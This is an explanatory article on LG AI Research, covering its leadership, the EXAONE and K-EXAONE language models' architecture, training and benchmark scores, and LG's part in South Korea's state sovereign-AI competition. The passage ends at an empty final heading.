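# LG AI Research: its leaders, the EXAONE models and Korean sovereign AI

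## The institute and the people who have led it

LG AI Research (LG AI연구원) is the artificial intelligence institute of LG Group, one of South Korea's largest conglomerates. It opened in December 2020 under Bae Kyung-hoon, who left in July 2025 to become South Korea's science minister. Honglak Lee and Lim Woo-hyung have run it together since then. LG Group consists of separate companies under a holding company, LG Corp., which Koo Kwang-mo has chaired since 2018. The companies include LG Electronics (appliances and televisions), LG Energy Solution (batteries), LG Chem (chemicals) and LG Innotek (camera modules and chip substrates). Others sell displays, cosmetics, IT services and mobile subscriptions.

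The institute's main product is EXAONE, a family of AI models that dates from 2021. The general EXAONE models are foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. A model's parameters are the numbers it learns in training, and their count is the usual measure of its size. A token is the unit of text a language model reads and writes, often a word or part of one. A model has open weights when its developer publishes the parameters for download, under a licence that may or may not allow commercial use. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models.

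### Koo's decision and the money behind it

Koo set up the institute to compete for AI talent worldwide, according to 박 (2026), in *LG그룹, AI·기술인재 전진배치…구광모 '인재경영' 인사에 반영[종합]*. Its staff grew from 70 to 190 in the first year, LG AI Research reported in 2022. By then it had recruited Honglak Lee from the University of Michigan, Moontae Lee from the University of Illinois and Jungyun Seo, a senior scholar of language processing at Sogang University in Seoul.

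In that first period, the institute counted 18 problems solved for LG companies and 18 papers at leading AI conferences. By September 2026, the counts had risen to more than 100 industrial problems, 368 papers and over 1,000 patent applications, according to 장 (2026), in *[AI는 지금] 임우형 LG AI연구원장 "AI 경쟁, 성능만으론 안돼…전문가 AI로 승부수*. Conference reviewers assessed the papers, but the institute itself decides which industrial problems count as solved.

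LG AI Research belongs to LG Management Development Institute (LG경영개발원), a group-level body, rather than to any of the manufacturing companies, so it works for all of them. LG companies bring it problems from their factories and offices, send staff for training, and use the results in their businesses.

EXAONE was the first project the institute tried to start. Lim attended the meeting where the developers presented the plan to Koo and LG's management, and he described it to The Asia Business Daily in 2025. The team had decided to secure language model technology first and thought the group as a whole should pay for it. Koo asked whether this was the right direction from a researcher's point of view. When they said yes, he said it was worth investing in. Lim did not give the sum but called it "a significant amount of money".

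This flattering story about the chairman was told years later by someone who got the funding, but the dates support one part of it. EXAONE appeared in December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT made language models a commercial success, so Koo was funding something with no proven market.

In July 2023, LG (2023) described plans to spend 3.6 trillion won, then a little under 3 billion US dollars, on AI and data research over five years. The plan covered the whole group, and EXAONE's share cannot be worked out from the total.

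### Bae Kyung-hoon, 2020 to 2025

Bae, born in 1976, earned his bachelor's, master's and doctoral degrees at Kwangwoon University in Seoul, with the doctorate in electrical engineering. In 2006 he was a senior researcher at a joint venture between Samsung Techwin and the French defence firm Thales, and from 2011 to 2016 he was a research and development manager at the mobile operator SK Telecom. He joined LG in 2016 as an AI specialist and worked at its economic research institute, its science park and its own mobile operator, LG Uplus, where he led AI research. In December 2020 he became the first head of the new LG AI Research.

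Under Bae, the institute released a new model or a new use for one nearly every year. EXAONE 1.0, which handled both text and images, came out in December 2021. Two months later Tilda, an "AI artist" built on the model, contributed to a show at New York Fashion Week. EXAONE 2.0, which was trained in Korean and English on about 45 million specialist documents and 350 million images, followed in July 2023. In 2024 the institute released EXAONE 3.0, which it calls Korea's first open-source research model, and that December it gave LG's office staff an assistant called ChatEXAONE. EXAONE Deep, which reasons through a problem before it answers, came out in March 2025, and EXAONE 4.0 followed in July, the month Bae left.

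At an event days after his departure, the institute reported over 5.1 million total EXAONE downloads and more than 50,000 ChatEXAONE users among LG employees (LG AI Research, *AI for industrial sites evolves into the EXAONE Ecosystem!*). The second figure is more informative, because a download may be an automated copy that nobody ever runs, while the ChatEXAONE figure counts office workers who, by the institute's account, were actively using it.

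President Lee Jae Myung nominated Bae as minister of science and ICT in June 2025, and Bae took office as both minister and deputy prime minister on 16 July. His ministry runs the state competition for home-grown foundation models, and his former institute won a place in it that August.

### Honglak Lee and Lim Woo-hyung

LG named two successors, Lee Honglak and Lim Woohyung, on 21 July 2025, and they started the same day. Lee continued to lead the US research organisation and was tasked with bringing advanced techniques into the institute and finding researchers abroad. Lim took charge of the institute's overall operations in Korea and the expansion of services built on EXAONE. *LG AI Research Appoints Lee Honglak and Lim Woohyung as New Co-Heads*, in The Asia Business Daily, describes this division of duties, which closely matches the two men's careers.

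Lee, born in 1977, has been a professor of computer science at Michigan since 2010. Before becoming co-head, he ran LG's Global AI Center in Ann Arbor, the university's home town. His early research was on how networks can learn useful features without labels. In 2009, Lee, Roger Grosse, Rajesh Ranganath and colleagues trained a network on unlabelled photographs (*Convolutional Deep Belief Networks for Scalable Unsupervised Learning of Hierarchical Representations*). Its lower layers learned to respond to edges, and its higher layers to parts of objects such as faces and cars.

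He later worked on prediction, writing *Action-Conditional Video Prediction using Deep Networks in Atari Games* (2015) with Junhyuk Oh and others at Michigan. Their networks predicted a video game's next frames from its recent frames and the player's move. In some games, the predictions stayed realistic and useful for choosing moves for about 100 steps. Lee also worked at Google Brain, which was then Google's deep-learning group, and co-wrote *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (2019) there with Danijar Hafner and others. The agent in that paper learned a compressed model of its surroundings from images and chose its actions by first trying them out in the model.

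This work bears directly on what Lee wants from LG. In LG AI Research's *Opening the Next Chapter with New Leadership*, an interview with both men on the institute's site, he calls his aim "Interactive AI", meaning systems that act on the world as well as answer questions about it. These include agentic AI, which plans and carries out tasks on computers, and physical AI, which does so through robots, sensors and production equipment. Both need a "world model", which for Lee is a model that has learned how a domain works, including its causes, well enough to predict it. He wants separate world models for separate fields, each using the data its field produces, such as time series for business decisions or images and sensor readings for a production line. On top of these he wants agents that break a goal into smaller tasks and use tools, and a platform that adapts the whole system to a customer's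 data.

Lim, born in 1978, specializes in machine learning and speech recognition. He built consumer AI services at several IT companies, joined LG Electronics in 2019 as a research fellow, and headed the institute's Data Intelligence Lab, where he used EXAONE on problems from LG companies. He says the institute's research should produce "practical ROI", a return on the money spent, and not stay in the laboratory. He says this is hard because every industry keeps its data in its own formats and runs its processes its own way, and because a wrong prediction reduces output, loses money or compromises safety.

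The two aims overlap more than they appear to, since Lee's platform is roughly the same thing as Lim's business, but one can be checked much sooner than the other. LG can find out within months whether a model has saved a factory money. It is uncertain whether domain-specific world models will let robots run a plant, and it may take years of research to find out.

A shortage of computing power also pushes both men towards industry. In a joint interview in September 2025, they told The Asia Business Daily that their computing infrastructure was "absolutely insufficient" compared with what the Chinese state gives Chinese companies. Their answer was good field data and models for particular industries, which a conglomerate with factories can supply and a rival with more chips may lack. Lee does not expect the AI race to ease. In September 2026, two days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario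 Amodei, urged AI companies to slow the improvement of their most advanced models, Lee said he had seen no evidence that anyone was doing so, though he thought companies had become more careful about releases (Nam, 2026, *LG AI Research seeks to address industrial challenges with 'expert' AI models*).

### The specialist models of September 2026

Lee made that remark at the institute's annual event, the LG AI Talk Concert, on 14 September 2026. The event was mainly a display of what Lim calls "expert AI", models that are each built for one kind of industrial work. Nearly all the performance figures come from LG or its customers.

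EXAONE Tabular works on tables of numbers and categories, such as the temperatures, pressures and test results that a production line records. A conventional machine-learning model learns one process, and engineers must retrain it whenever the product or the process changes. Tabular was trained in advance on more than 100 million items of table data, so an engineer can give it a small sample from a new process as context and get predictions without retraining it. With each prediction it also gives a distribution of likely outcomes, which helps users judge how far to trust it. It has only about 26 million parameters, so it can run on a server inside the factory with no outside connection.

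LG Innotek has tried Tabular in production. Yoo Jeong-seon, who is responsible for AI transformation there, said that retraining the old models took at least 14 days of production data, while Tabular needed 50 hours at most. 김 (2026), in *LG, 제조·금융·과학에 '엑사원' 투입…전문가 AI 사업화 속도*, reports this comparison alongside LG's claim of an 85 per cent cut in response time. Fourteen days is 336 hours, and 50 hours is 15 per cent of that, so the claim appears to measure a shorter wait for data. That matters on a production line that changes often, but it is not a fall in defects or costs. On accuracy, Yoo said only that the predictions were good enough to persuade customers. LG's own tests also found that predictions were stable with a fifth of the input data missing.

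According to 장, Tabular ranked second overall on TabArena, a public leaderboard for models of this type, and first in classification and in predictions with several categories.

EXAONE Omni-Inspect looks for defects in photographs of parts. Existing inspection systems need new images and retraining for each new product, which takes weeks or months. LG designed Omni-Inspect to work from images and a written prompt instead. In September, LG had not yet put it on a real inspection line but planned to do so before the end of 2026.

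LG's most striking speed-up came from EXAONE Discovery, which designs molecules and predicts the results of synthesis. Working with LG Household & Health Care, the institute used it to screen 420,000 candidate substances and pick one, ramsidil, in a day. LG says this discovery process usually takes 22 months. The comparison is misleading if readers take it to mean a finished product, because a computer search is only the start of developing one. Nam is careful to say that ramsidil "could help prevent hair loss". In 2023, LG expected Discovery to cut research and development from 40 months to five.

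The next step is a laboratory that runs itself, which LG planned to start at the end of 2026. Discovery would choose an experiment, robots would carry it out, and the result would go into the model's training data before the next choice. The system would run precise experiments around molecules that look promising and search more widely where it has little information. It would also rule out experiments that are dangerous or beyond the equipment's range of temperature and pressure. Researchers would still make the final decisions.

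EXAONE BI, for "business intelligence", is already on sale. Several AI agents split the work of gathering data, forecasting and writing an explanation. Every day they cover about 8,000 companies listed in Korea and the United States, and give each one a score for its share price over the next four weeks. The London Stock Exchange Group sells the service to investors abroad, and the Korean market-data firm Koscom has offered a domestic version since July 2026. *LG, 산업 현장 파고드는 '전문가 AI' 공개⋯자율공장 정조준* (황, 2026) lists the National Pension Service among the customers. Having big clients is a good sign, but it doesn't show how often the forecasts came true.

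Reports differ on how much all this has saved LG. Lee Hwa-young, the institute's head of AI business development, said that "each" project was saving tens of billions of won, according to 황 (2026), in *LG AI연구원 "삼성도 원하면 '엑사원 태뷸러' 제공⋯누구와도 협력*. On the same day, 김 (2026), in *LG AI연구원 "엑사원 외부 공급 계획…프런티어 모델 도전 병행*, wrote that "some" projects had reached savings or extra profit on that scale. The second account is much easier to believe, because savings of even 20 billion won on each of more than 100 projects would total over 2 trillion won.

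Customers outside the group may provide a better test, because they have no reason to favor LG. The institute plans to sell Tabular to hospitals, drug makers and energy companies, and Lee Hwa-young said even Samsung could have it. LG gave no revenue target.

### Who holds which post

LG announced its executive appointments for 2027 on 19 November 2026. The changes listed in *하범종 LG 사장, LG경영개발원장 내정…그룹 감사·경영진단 총괄* (박, 2026) do not include either co-head's post. Lim therefore remains co-head, and Lee remains co-head and Chief Scientist of AI, the title he was using in September. Lee was also due to be the first dean of the LG AI Graduate School, a government-accredited in-house school that the group launched in March 2026. Both men have a new boss, Ha Beom-jong, who was previously head of management support at the holding company. LG chose him to run LG Management Development Institute and direct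 audits across the group.

Kim Yi-reun heads the EXAONE Lab, the team that builds the language models. Older material names Jinsik Lee, who held the post at the July 2025 event. Kim took over in 2026, according to 이 (2026), in *[프로필] 김이른 LG AI연구원 수석연구위원*. He has three computer science degrees from KAIST, the Korean science and technology university, spent ten years at LG Electronics and has worked on EXAONE since 2022. In the November round, he and Kang Byung-jun of the Physical Intelligence Lab, which works on AI for robots and machinery, both rose to *sangmu*, the first executive rank.

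The promotions came while LG was struggling to keep staff. Choi Jung-kyu, who had led the agent group and much of LG's work for the state competition, left in the first half of 2026 for KT Estate, the property arm of the telecoms group KT (정, 2026, *KT에스테이트, 최정규 전 LG AI연구원 그룹장 영입*). In August the institute asked courts to enforce non-compete terms against a former researcher who had joined the rival developer Upstage and a former executive who had gone to KT. A court rejected the request against the researcher at first instance.

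At the same time, LG was reportedly sounding out researchers at competitors about joining the EXAONE team (장, 2026, *LG AI연구원, 엑사원·피지컬 AI 전문가 임원 발탁…인재 확보전 대응*). The November round also brought in Nam Ju-hyun from LG Energy Solution to handle hiring, pay and retention, as head of the institute's People Unit and chief human resources officer of its parent body. Kim's lab has until January 2027 to finish the next large EXAONE model.

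## How the EXAONE language models are built and how they score

LG develops two lines of language models. The general EXAONE models run from version 1.0 to 4.5, and those with open weights have at most 33 billion parameters. K-EXAONE is a much larger line that LG started in 2026 with government computing support. The model that Kim's lab must finish by January 2027 will be the next major version of K-EXAONE.

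| Model | Date | Parameters | What was new | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE 1.0 | December 2021 | 300 billion | Text and images | Weights not published |
| EXAONE 2.0 | July 2023 | – | Specialist documents, Korean and English | Weights not published |
| EXAONE 3.0 | August 2024 | 7.8 billion | First open weights | Research only |
| EXAONE 3.5 | December 2024 | Up to 32 billion | Better at following instructions | Research only |
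| EXAONE Deep | March 2025 | Up to 32 billion | Reasons before it answers | Research only |
| EXAONE 4.0 | July 2025 | 1.2 and 32 billion | Quick and reasoning modes in one model, tool use | Research and education |
| K-EXAONE | January 2026 | 236 billion (23 billion active) | Mixture of experts | LG's own licence, limited commercial use |
| EXAONE 4.5 | 2026 | 33 billion | Images again, with open weights | Open weights |
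| K-EXAONE 2.0 | July 2026 | 750 billion (37 billion active) | Enlarged from K-EXAONE | Apache 2.0 |
| K-EXAONE 2.5 | November 2026 | As 2.0 | More training for agent work | Free online access |

LG loosened its terms gradually. It first offered its open weights free for research and academic use, then extended this to schools and other educational institutions with EXAONE 4.0, according to LG AI Research's *Unveiling EXAONE 4.0, the next generation of hybrid AI*. K-EXAONE's licence let companies use and modify the model commercially, but they needed a separate agreement with LG before distributing it, or making it available to third parties, for commercial purposes. So a factory could run K-EXAONE on its own servers, but a software firm had to negotiate with LG before selling it to customers. One clause makes the licence irrevocable, though another lets LG revoke it after a breach.

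LG released K-EXAONE 2.0 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets anyone use, change, sell and redistribute a model. This removed the need to negotiate and the old licence's bans on uses such as spreading false information. LG was partly catching up with SK Telecom, a rival in the state competition. SK Telecom had used Apache 2.0 since its first model there, 서 (2026) notes in *750B 초거대부터 최대 처리 토큰 수 100만개까지…'독파모 4강' 스펙 비교*.

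### Inside K-EXAONE

The open EXAONE models before K-EXAONE were dense, meaning that every parameter helps process every token. K-EXAONE is a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. *K-EXAONE Technical Report* (Choi, Choi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 48 successive layers and 128 experts in every layer after the first. A small component called a router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the best eight. One further expert processes every token.

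As a result, only about 23 billion of the 236 billion parameters, just under 10 per cent, are active for a given token. This reduces computation but not memory use, because the next token may use different experts and so all the parameters must stay in memory. If the router keeps choosing the same few experts, the others learn little, so LG penalised uneven choices during training.

The saving is easy to see in the training compute. A standard estimate multiplies the active parameters by the number of training tokens and then by six, since each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token and four more when training adjusts it. K-EXAONE trained on 11 trillion tokens:

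6 × 23 billion × 11 trillion ≈ 1.52 × 10^24 operations

That exactly matches LG's stated figure. LG probably used the same formula, so the match shows that its numbers are consistent, but not that anyone measured the computing the chips actually did. The technical report *EXAONE 4.0* (2025) gives a figure of 2.69 × 10^24 operations for the larger EXAONE 4.0 model. It took that many because all 32 billion of its parameters were active and it trained on 14 trillion tokens. K-EXAONE has seven times as many parameters but took about 43 per cent less computing to pre-train.

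LG also had to keep long texts affordable. A language model uses a mechanism called attention to relate each token to earlier ones, and to avoid repeating work it stores a set of numbers for every earlier token in every layer. This store, the cache, grows with the text. K-EXAONE limits it with hybrid attention, which LG introduced in EXAONE 4.0. Twelve layers can look back over the whole text, and the other 36 see only the latest 128 tokens. At the maximum length of 262,144 tokens, the number of stored entries is:

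Hybrid attention: 12 × 262,144 + 36 × 128 = 3,150,336

Full attention: 48 × 262,144 = 12,582,912

At 2,048 numbers per entry and two bytes per number, the hybrid cache takes up about 13 gigabytes, roughly a quarter of the full cache's 52.

In EXAONE 4.0, the sliding-window layers each attended to 4,096 tokens. K-EXAONE cuts this to 128, which shrinks the cache only slightly at the maximum length, where the 12 global-attention layers take up nearly all the space, but a lot for ordinary documents. For a text of 8,192 tokens, K-EXAONE's cache is 26 per cent of the size it would be if every layer attended to the full text. With the older setting, it would be 62.5 per cent.

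Two smaller changes make K-EXAONE faster. LG enlarged the model's vocabulary from about 100,000 tokens to 150,000 and made some common phrases into single tokens. LG AI Research's *Korea's Flagship AI, Completed with Proprietary Technology* gives "New York" as an example. An average token now covers about 30 per cent more text. The model also has a small extra module that drafts one token ahead for the main model to check, which makes text generation about 1.5 times as fast.

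### How LG trained it

LG pre-trained K-EXAONE in three stages, moving from general knowledge to specialist subjects and then to reasoning. For the last stage, it generated step-by-step reasoning about existing documents and added it to the originals. It then increased the length of text the model could handle from about 8,000 tokens to 32,000, and then to 262,144. Training on long texts can make a model worse at short ones, so LG mixed in short samples from the earlier data. It repeated the training until K-EXAONE could almost always find a fact hidden in a long text.

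At this point the model could continue a text but was not yet a useful assistant. LG then used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example responses to instructions. Real software for practising tool use is expensive to set up, so LG used language models to generate simulated environments, each with a test of success. It discarded the unrealistic and unsolvable ones, which left hundreds of tasks.

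After fine-tuning came reinforcement learning on mathematics, code, science and instruction following, where a program or another model can check the result. K-EXAONE writes several answers to the same question, and each receives a score. The training method then compares each score with the average of the others. Suppose four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 1:

Each right answer: 1 − (1 + 0 + 0) / 3 = +2/3

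Each wrong answer: 0 − (1 + 1 + 0) / 3 = −2/3

Training makes answers with positive values more likely and those with negative values less likely. A right answer counts for more when right answers are rare. For example, if only one answer in four is right, it gets +1 and each wrong one gets −1/3. LG then rescales the values across the whole batch of questions to have an average of zero and a standard deviation of one.

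When all four answers are right, each gets 1 − 1 = 0, and when all four are wrong, each gets 0 − 0 = 0. In both cases the model has no better or worse answer to learn from, so LG drops the question.

LG's plain-language account of K-EXAONE contradicts this. According to that account, LG AI Research keeps the questions that the model always gets wrong and uses a small penalty to steer it away from its mistakes. *EXAONE 4.0* describes the same penalty, but the paper's formula cannot produce it. The values for each question always add up to zero, so the batch average is also zero, and subtracting it does not change the values for the all-wrong answers. If LG's code follows its published formula, K-EXAONE lost nothing when LG dropped these questions.

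LG handles tone and creative writing, which checkable rewards do not cover, in a last stage called preference learning. K-EXAONE again writes several responses to each request. Fixed rules and a model with written criteria rate them, and LG rescales the ratings so that the best response gets +1 and the worst gets −1. Training then shifts K-EXAONE towards the higher-rated responses.

### The scores of January 2026

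In mathematics, K-EXAONE performed about as well as similar open-weight models when its reasoning mode was on. It scored 92.8 on AIME 2025, an American school competition, compared with 92.3 for Qwen3-235B, a model of the same size from China's Alibaba, and 93.1 for DeepSeek-V3.2, which is almost three times as large. With reasoning off, K-EXAONE scored 44.6 and the corresponding Qwen3 model scored 70.3.

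K-EXAONE's results were more mixed in software work. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real bugs in software projects, it scored 49.4, above Qwen3's 25.0 but below DeepSeek's 73.1. It also trailed OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which scored 62.4 with half as many parameters. On LG's own test of everyday programming, K-EXAONE improved on EXAONE 4.0 by almost nine points, but Choi and colleagues found it weak at maintaining code over time.

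K-EXAONE is much larger than EXAONE 4.0, but the two scored about the same on KMMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge of Korean professions. K-EXAONE scored 67.3 and EXAONE 4.0 scored 67.7.

LG told Digital Today that K-EXAONE averaged 72 points over 13 tests in the first evaluation of the state competition. The independent benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave it 32 points on its Intelligence Index, which placed it seventh among open-weight models worldwide. Six of the top ten were Chinese and three were American, according to the Asia Business Daily's *LG Unveils Proprietary AI Foundation Model "K-ExaOne," Ranks 7th Globally*. Seventh place is creditable for a first model of this size, but the ranking dates from January and does not include K-EXAONE 2.0 or 2.5.

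### Enlarging the model to 750 billion parameters

LG built K-EXAONE 2.0 by keeping the parameters that K-EXAONE had already learned and extending the network around them, as 이 (2026), in *[AI는 지금] LG, 더 크게 진화한 'K-엑사원'…확산 속도전*, explains. This method, called upcycling, avoids training a model from scratch. Developers commonly fill the new parts with copies of existing ones, so the larger network works from the start, and then train it until the copies specialize.

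K-EXAONE 2.0 is deeper and wider than its predecessor, with 78 layers instead of 48 and 256 experts in most layers instead of 128. Each token still goes to eight chosen experts and one shared expert. The total parameter count therefore more than tripled, while the number of active parameters rose only from 23 billion to 37 billion, which is about 5 per cent of the new total.

The added depth made some of the numbers passing through the later layers grow out of control. LG AI Research solved this by capping these numbers at a point inside each layer. It then continued pre-training, added a round that focused on difficult material, and finished with post-training.

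K-EXAONE 2.0 is much harder to run than the first K-EXAONE. LG had promoted the first version as a model for Nvidia's older A100-class chips, but its instructions for 2.0 use 16 of the newer H200 chips in two servers. At two bytes each, the model's 750 billion parameters take up 1.5 terabytes of memory, and the cache needs more.

LG compared the new model with three Chinese open-weight models: Alibaba's Qwen3.5, Zhipu's GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. These are some of the 24 scores it published:

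| | K-EXAONE | K-EXAONE 2.0 | Qwen3.5 | GLM-5.1 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 236 billion | 750 billion | 397 billion | 754 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 49.4 | 68.2 | 76.4 | 73.6 | 80.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 30.3 | 43.8 | 51.3 | 61.8 | 64.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 13.6 | 18.3 | 28.7 | 31.0 | 37.7 |
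| OpenAI-MRCR (finding items in long texts) | 52.3 | 94.4 | 93.0 | 71.5 | 92.9 |
| AA-LCR (reasoning over long texts) | 53.5 | 56.2 | 65.7 | 62.3 | 66.3 |
| KMMLU-Pro (Korean professional knowledge) | 67.3 | 69.1 | 77.4 | 75.8 | 80.5 |
| CLIcK (Korean language and culture) | 83.9 | 84.2 | 88.9 | 88.7 | 91.6 |

Two of the 24 tests measure safety. On 17 of the other 22, K-EXAONE 2.0 came last of the four current models. Its plain average over the 22 is about 71, against 74 for GLM-5.1, 75 for Qwen3.5 and 79 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Qwen3.5 scored higher than K-EXAONE 2.0 on 19 of the 22 tests, even though it has about half as many parameters and uses fewer than half as many for each token.

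K-EXAONE 2.0 beat all three on only one capability test, OpenAI-MRCR. It scored 94.4, just 1.4 points ahead of Qwen3.5, though LG AI Research's announcement compared it with GLM-5.1's 71.5, which makes the lead look much larger. The score is still an impressive improvement on its predecessor's 52.3. The two models have almost the same mix of layers, with about a quarter able to attend to the whole text, so hybrid attention probably wasn't holding the first model back. But finding a passage is easier than reasoning about it, and K-EXAONE 2.0 gained less than three points on AA-LCR, which tests reasoning over long texts.

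Although LG's model is meant to be a national one, all three Chinese competitors scored 4 to 11 points higher on the Korean tests KMMLU-Pro and CLIcK. Tripling the size of K-EXAONE had added less than two points on either test. A Korean buyer who cares only about the abilities these tests measure has little reason to choose LG's model, though one who needs a domestic supplier might accept the gap.

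LG reported that the average over all 24 tests rose from 63.3 to 70.1. The unweighted averages of the published scores are 66.9 and 73.3, so LG must have weighted the tests. The gain is six or seven points either way, but OpenAI-MRCR and one of the safety tests account for almost half of it, and scores fell slightly on four tests.

Lim acknowledged in August that the improvement might look modest. He told 박 (2026, *'K-엑사원' 독파모 3차수 진출…LG "글로벌 프런티어 AI 도전*) that LG could not close the gap with the big technology companies using small models alone and had to prove it could train and run a model this large. On that view, much of the benefit should come later, as LG trains the enlarged network further.

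### K-EXAONE 2.5

The first evidence came on 9 November 2026, when LG presented K-EXAONE 2.5, a version of 2.0 with more training. 황 (2026) and 전 (2026) both reported a 70 per cent gain in eight weeks in their headlines, *LG AI연구원, 'K-엑사원 2.5' 무료 개방⋯8주 만에 성능 70% 향상* and *LG AI연구원, 'K-엑사원 2.5' 무료로 푼다...8주 추가 학습에 성능 70%↑*. LG based the figure on a combined score over 24 measures but gave no starting value or formula. The figure cannot be a rise in the average that LG published in July, because a 70 per cent rise from 70.1 would be about 119, and the maximum is 100. LG must have used different tests or combined the scores in another way.

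LG measured the individual scores itself, and the benchmarks mostly test agent work. On AutomationBench, which covers office automation, K-EXAONE 2.5 scored 74.6, compared with 74.9 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 71.6 for GLM 5.3. On SWE-Bench Pro, which tests software engineering, it scored 59.2, compared with 58.4 for DeepSeek. DoNews' *LG AI 研究院宣布对外免费开放 K-EXAONE 2.5 模型 API* reports that the three models also had similar scores on Claw-Eval.

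K-EXAONE 2.5 scored 78.0 on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, between DeepSeek's 75.8 and GLM's 79.0. In January, the first K-EXAONE scored 31.4 with reasoning off, even though it had two helpers, both running on the same model. One summarized web pages, and the other condensed the search history every 50 steps. The two results may come from different set-ups, but a gap of almost 47 points still suggests that the models have improved substantially.

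These results put LG close to two current Chinese models in agent work, which it could not have claimed in July, but they do not show that it has caught up with the best open-weight models. In July LG compared its model with DeepSeek's large Pro model, but in November it chose one from the lighter Flash series. 황 also gives no new scores for the Korean tests on which K-EXAONE 2.0 had trailed.

LG describes 2.5 as a model for testing technology and plans to carry the training methods that worked into the version due in January. Developers and companies can use 2.5 for free through LG's platform.

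## LG and the state programme for sovereign AI

LG trains K-EXAONE for a state competition, the Sovereign AI Foundation Model Project. Sovereign AI is AI that a country can develop, run and control without depending on foreign suppliers. The Ministry of Science and ICT gives the competing teams computing power and data, and evaluates their models in stages, eliminating some teams. Koreans usually shorten the project's name to *dokpamo* (독파모).

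### The rules and the first round

The ministry chose five teams of organisations in August 2025, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Naver Cloud, NC AI and the start-up Upstage. The teams most needed GPUs, the chips that train large models. Bae told lawmakers that each company gets about 1,000 of them, according to 서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정*.

The ministry announced the first results on 15 January 2026. LG reported the highest score in all three parts of the evaluation, which were benchmarks, expert judgement and user judgement (The Asia Business Daily's *K-AI Passes First Evaluation*). Its benchmark score was 33.6 out of 40. SK Telecom and Upstage also advanced, while Naver Cloud and NC AI were eliminated.

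NC AI was eliminated because of its score, and Naver Cloud because it failed the test of independence. The image encoder in Naver's model, which turns pictures into numbers a language model can process, used parameters from Alibaba's Qwen. Naver replied that the core of the model was its own and that it had only borrowed a proven component. The ministry allowed teams to use open-source designs, but required them at a minimum to reset the parameters and train them themselves.

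Upstage had faced a similar accusation. The head of another start-up claimed that Upstage had derived its model from one by China's Zhipu, then apologised after Upstage showed its training records in public.

The ministry's rule is workable because anyone can compare two models' published parameters. But it requires less than "independent" suggests, since the teams may copy foreign designs and they train on Nvidia's chips. K-EXAONE 2.0 also started from existing parameters, but they came from LG's own earlier model.

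### August 2026: last on the index, first with the experts

The start-up Motif Technologies joined after the first round, so four teams competed in August for three places. The ministry also changed the scoring. It had the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis test the models for 25 of the 100 points. It raised the points for a model's wider usefulness from 10 to 15, because critics of the January round had wanted stricter checks on independence and practical value.

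서 (2026), in *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*, gives the best score and the four-team average for each part:

| Who or what judged | Points available | Best score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 25 | Motif, 11.9 | 9.48 |
| Tests by a state agency, the National Information Society Agency | 15 | SK Telecom, 13.4 | 13.05 |
| Ten outside experts | 35 | LG, 29.5 | 28.75 |
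| 49 heads of AI start-ups | 15 | SK Telecom, 11.6 | 10.53 |
| 185 members of the public | 10 | LG, 7.6 | 7.03 |

The experts came from industry, universities and research institutes, and they also checked that each model met the minimum standard of independence. The ministry chose the public panel at random within quotas for age and sex. It did not publish the teams' totals, so LG's overall rank is not publicly known.

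LG's weakest result was on the Artificial Analysis index. Motif scored 47, Upstage 37, SK Telecom 35 and LG 31, as 서 (2026) reports in *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'...후발 주자 모티프 선두(종합)*. If the ministry converted these scores in proportion, LG got just under 8 of the 25 points, about four fewer than Motif. LG did slightly better with human judges, and its score from the experts was less than a point above the average.

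Yet Motif was the team eliminated. Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister responsible, acknowledged its benchmark results but said it had rated lower than the others on usability and usefulness, which carried a lot of weight (정, 2026, *[뉴스줌인] 독파모 2차전, 벤치마크 1위도 탈락…'사용성'이 승부 갈랐다*). The gap between first and last was 4.0 points across all the benchmarks but 5.0 points among users, according to 안 (2026), in *독파모 3강에 LG AI연구원·SKT·업스테이지⋯"격차 미세⋯고성능 GPU 확대 계획"(상보)*. Ryu's explanation is therefore plausible, since a low enough user score could outweigh even the largest benchmark lead.

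In 서 (2026), *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언*, several academics and people in the industry criticised the programme's scoring. Kim Jang-hyun of Sungkyunkwan University wanted the ministry to set specific usability targets in advance, so that companies could prepare for them and accept the result. Lee Seung-hyun of Gachon University said usability should be measured by reproducible numbers, such as response times and running costs, rather than by a vote on impressions. Park Seung-hee, an executive at the data company Nara Knowledge Information, pointed out that users may be judging the interface and the connected tools as much as the model.

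These are serious objections to the parts of the evaluation in which LG did best. But not all the critics wanted benchmarks to count for more. Choi Byung-ho of Korea University thought global tests could not show whether a model suits Korea's factories, language, culture and security needs. Lee warned that giving an outside index too much weight would steer public money towards doing well on a foreign leaderboard. He proposed using such an index either as a pass mark or for 20 to 30 per cent of the score, a range that already included the ministry's 25 per cent.

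### The last round

The ministry plans to cut the three remaining teams to two in early 2027, so LG wants its next model ready in January. The ministry has promised all three teams more Nvidia B200 chips. In October, officials were still discussing the selection criteria with the competing companies.

It is also unclear what the winners will get. Ryu said the ministry would choose the two teams as planned but had not decided whether to keep supporting them in the same way, according to 안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진" [일문일답]*. A few days earlier, after press reports that the ministry might rethink the project, Bae had written on Facebook that the project would continue. He added that the focus should now be on developing more contenders rather than eliminating some. GPUs were scarce when the ministry designed the contest, but he said supply had since grown a great deal.

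### The case for a Korean model

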